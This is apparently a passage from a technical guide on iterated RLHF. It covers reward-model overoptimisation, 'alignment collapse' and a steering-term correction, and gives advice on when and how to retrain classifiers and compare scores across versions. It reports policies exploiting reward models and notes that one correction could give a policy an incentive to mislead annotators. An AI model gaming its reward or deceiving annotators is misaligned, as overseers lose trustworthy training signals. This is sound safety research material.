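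Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how best to retrain a reward model over repeated rounds of RLHF. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and optimized a policy against it. They repeated most configurations eight times.

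Later reward models were harder to exploit. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far from the starting model. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance for every way of combining the preference data, as long as the policy was reset to the starting model. The gains were small after three rounds, and some overoptimization (a rise in the reward without a matching rise in the gold score) remained after four.

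Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training on only the latest comparisons did worse, and so did training on a mixed sample the size of one round's data. The mixed sample was only slightly better than the latest data alone, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by providing more labels. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or averaging their scores, was not clearly better than using the latest reward model. Averaging scores came close to pooling only when the reward models were larger.

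The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable option. Continuing from the latest policy was the least reliable, because a policy that had overoptimized in the second round did not recover when it got a better reward model. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reward. Starting from an average of the old and new policies' weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

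Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, continued from the latest policy for up to five stages, and the win rate kept rising, although the last stage added only half a point. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05, against 0.0001 in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, so their policies had probably deteriorated less before each retraining. A developer can therefore continue from the current policy if the last audit found that it was still improving. If true quality has already fallen, going back to a checkpoint from before the decline is safer.

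These experiments used small models and a gold model that was always consistent. Human annotators make mistakes and are sometimes misled by the same outputs as the classifier, so the benefit of each round is likely to be smaller in practice.

### When the policy shapes its own classifier

Retraining on the policy's outputs creates a feedback loop, because the policy determines which responses the next reward model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model adapts to it. They show that the gradient of the policy's long-run objective consists of the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a steering term, which accounts for how the policy's current responses will change the reward model at the next retraining. Standard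 training omits the steering term.

Their exact formula is too expensive to compute for large models. For a reward model trained by squared error, a simpler approximation adds this correction to the reward of a response $x$:

$$-\gamma\,\big(r(x) - u(x)\big)\,\lVert \nabla r(x) \rVert^2.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $u$ is the response's true value and $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. If a response scores 5 but is worth only 2, and $\gamma$ times the last factor is 0.5, the correction is −1.5 and the policy receives a reward of 3.5. The correction is positive when a response scores below its true value.

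Gauthier and colleagues call the failure caused by omitting this term "alignment collapse". The policy keeps writing responses that the reward model overrates, these responses fill the reward model's training data, and the errors persist. This can happen even when the labels are correct, because a small reward model may be able to fix its scores for one kind of response only by distorting them for another, which the policy can exploit next. In simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences, and a larger one helped substantially even without the correction. In their main simulation, the reward model trained only on the latest 50 samples, so it could also lose what it had learned from earlier ones. In Wolf and colleagues' study, policies did best with pooled data and a fresh start each round, which probably protects against this kind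 of loop.

The true value $u$ is unknown in practice. The proposed substitute is the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered the score, the previous score was too high, and the new one may be too.

They tested both versions on a Llama policy with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight responses and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. A separate language model compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that used true preferences beat standard training 63.2% of the time, and the practical version did so 54.6% of the time.

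The 63.2% is hard to interpret because that version uses the true preferences when choosing among responses, while standard training does not. In the practical version, the corrected policy won on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Neither p-value accounts for differences between training runs. The reward model in this test was also unusually limited, because the experimenters retrained only its final layer. Enlarging the reward model and pooling the data are simpler remedies to try first.

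The correction also relies on correct labels. If a response fools both the annotators and the reward model, retraining will raise its score, and the steering term will reward the policy for writing it. A policy that accounts for its effect on the reward model would then have an extra incentive to mislead annotators.

### When to retrain

The developer should retrain when an audit within each prompt type finds that the error rates and the predictive values have both moved by more than a preset amount. Retraining is also necessary if the classifier supplies the reward and its $J$ has fallen close to zero, or if the rubric has changed. A changed acceptance rate alone is not a reason to retrain. In the studies described earlier, exploitation began as early as step 68, so a small audit every 50 to 100 steps would be a reasonable start.

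Retraining more often can make the final policy worse, as Ackermann and colleagues found when they retrained more often than once every 100,000 samples. They suspect the cause is PPO's value network, which predicts the reward a response will earn. They reset this network with each new reward model, and it stayed inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 samples. GRPO has no value network, so it may not have this problem.

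Some training methods update the classifier at every step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates the classifier on examples with human feedback before using it to score the rest of the data, so that the policy never learns from an outdated version. But *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind deteriorated sharply after some number of batches, and that a small change to the policy update prevented this.

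When an audit calls for retraining, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Pause the run and keep a copy of the old classifier.
2. Label a random sample of the current policy's responses, and split it by prompt into a training part and a calibration part.
3. Train the new classifier on the training part together with all the older training labels. Relabel or drop any that annotators produced under a different rubric.
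4. Measure the new classifier's error rates on the calibration part.
5. Set the thresholds, corrections and KL coefficient again.
6. Resume from a checkpoint that was still improving by the true labels.

Old labels are worth keeping because a classifier trained only on recent responses might fail to detect earlier mistakes if the policy starts making them again. When the pooled data becomes too large to train on, using a sample from every round is a reasonable compromise.

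The new classifier needs a new calibration set because it makes different errors and the policy's outputs have changed. The training labels can't be reused for this, since a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on examples it was trained on. Suppose the developer in case C labels 1,000 responses and reserves 300 of them for calibration. About 138 of the 300 will be unacceptable, so a measured false-positive rate of 0.10 would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If the developer chose the responses by verdict, the developer has to weight them in the calibration, as in an audit.

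The KL coefficient needs rechecking because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If the new reward model's scores are twice as spread out as the old ones, the same coefficient lets the policy move much further from the reference model.

### Comparing scores across versions

Scores from before and after a retraining are measurements by different instruments. Suppose the developer in case C replaces the judge with one that accepts 85% of acceptable responses and 5% of unacceptable ones:

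| Responses | True base rate | Old judge accepts | New judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 34% | 29% |
| Current policy | 0.54 | 87% | 48% |

On the training curve, the acceptance rate drops from 87% to 48% at the moment of the switch, although the policy has not changed. Comparing the old judge's first score with the new judge's latest gives a rise from 34% to 48%, which is also wrong. The developer has to rescore the starting model's stored responses with the new judge. The comparison then shows a rise from 29% to 48%, and dividing those 19 points by the new judge's $J$ of 0.8 gives the true gain of 24 points.

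This works only if the new judge has the same error rates on old and new responses. The developer can check this on the original calibration set without buying any labels, as long as none of the responses in that set have been used in training. If the rates differ, the developer needs to correct each set of responses using its own rates.

Rescoring matters even more for reward models, because their zero point and scale are arbitrary. If one version of the reward model gives an average reward of 1.2 and the next gives 0.9, the developer can't tell from those averages whether the policy improved. Wolf and colleagues standardized the scores before comparing their reward models with the gold model. To follow a policy's progress, the developer should calculate the mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed set of stored responses, and use them to standardize the scores of every checkpoint.
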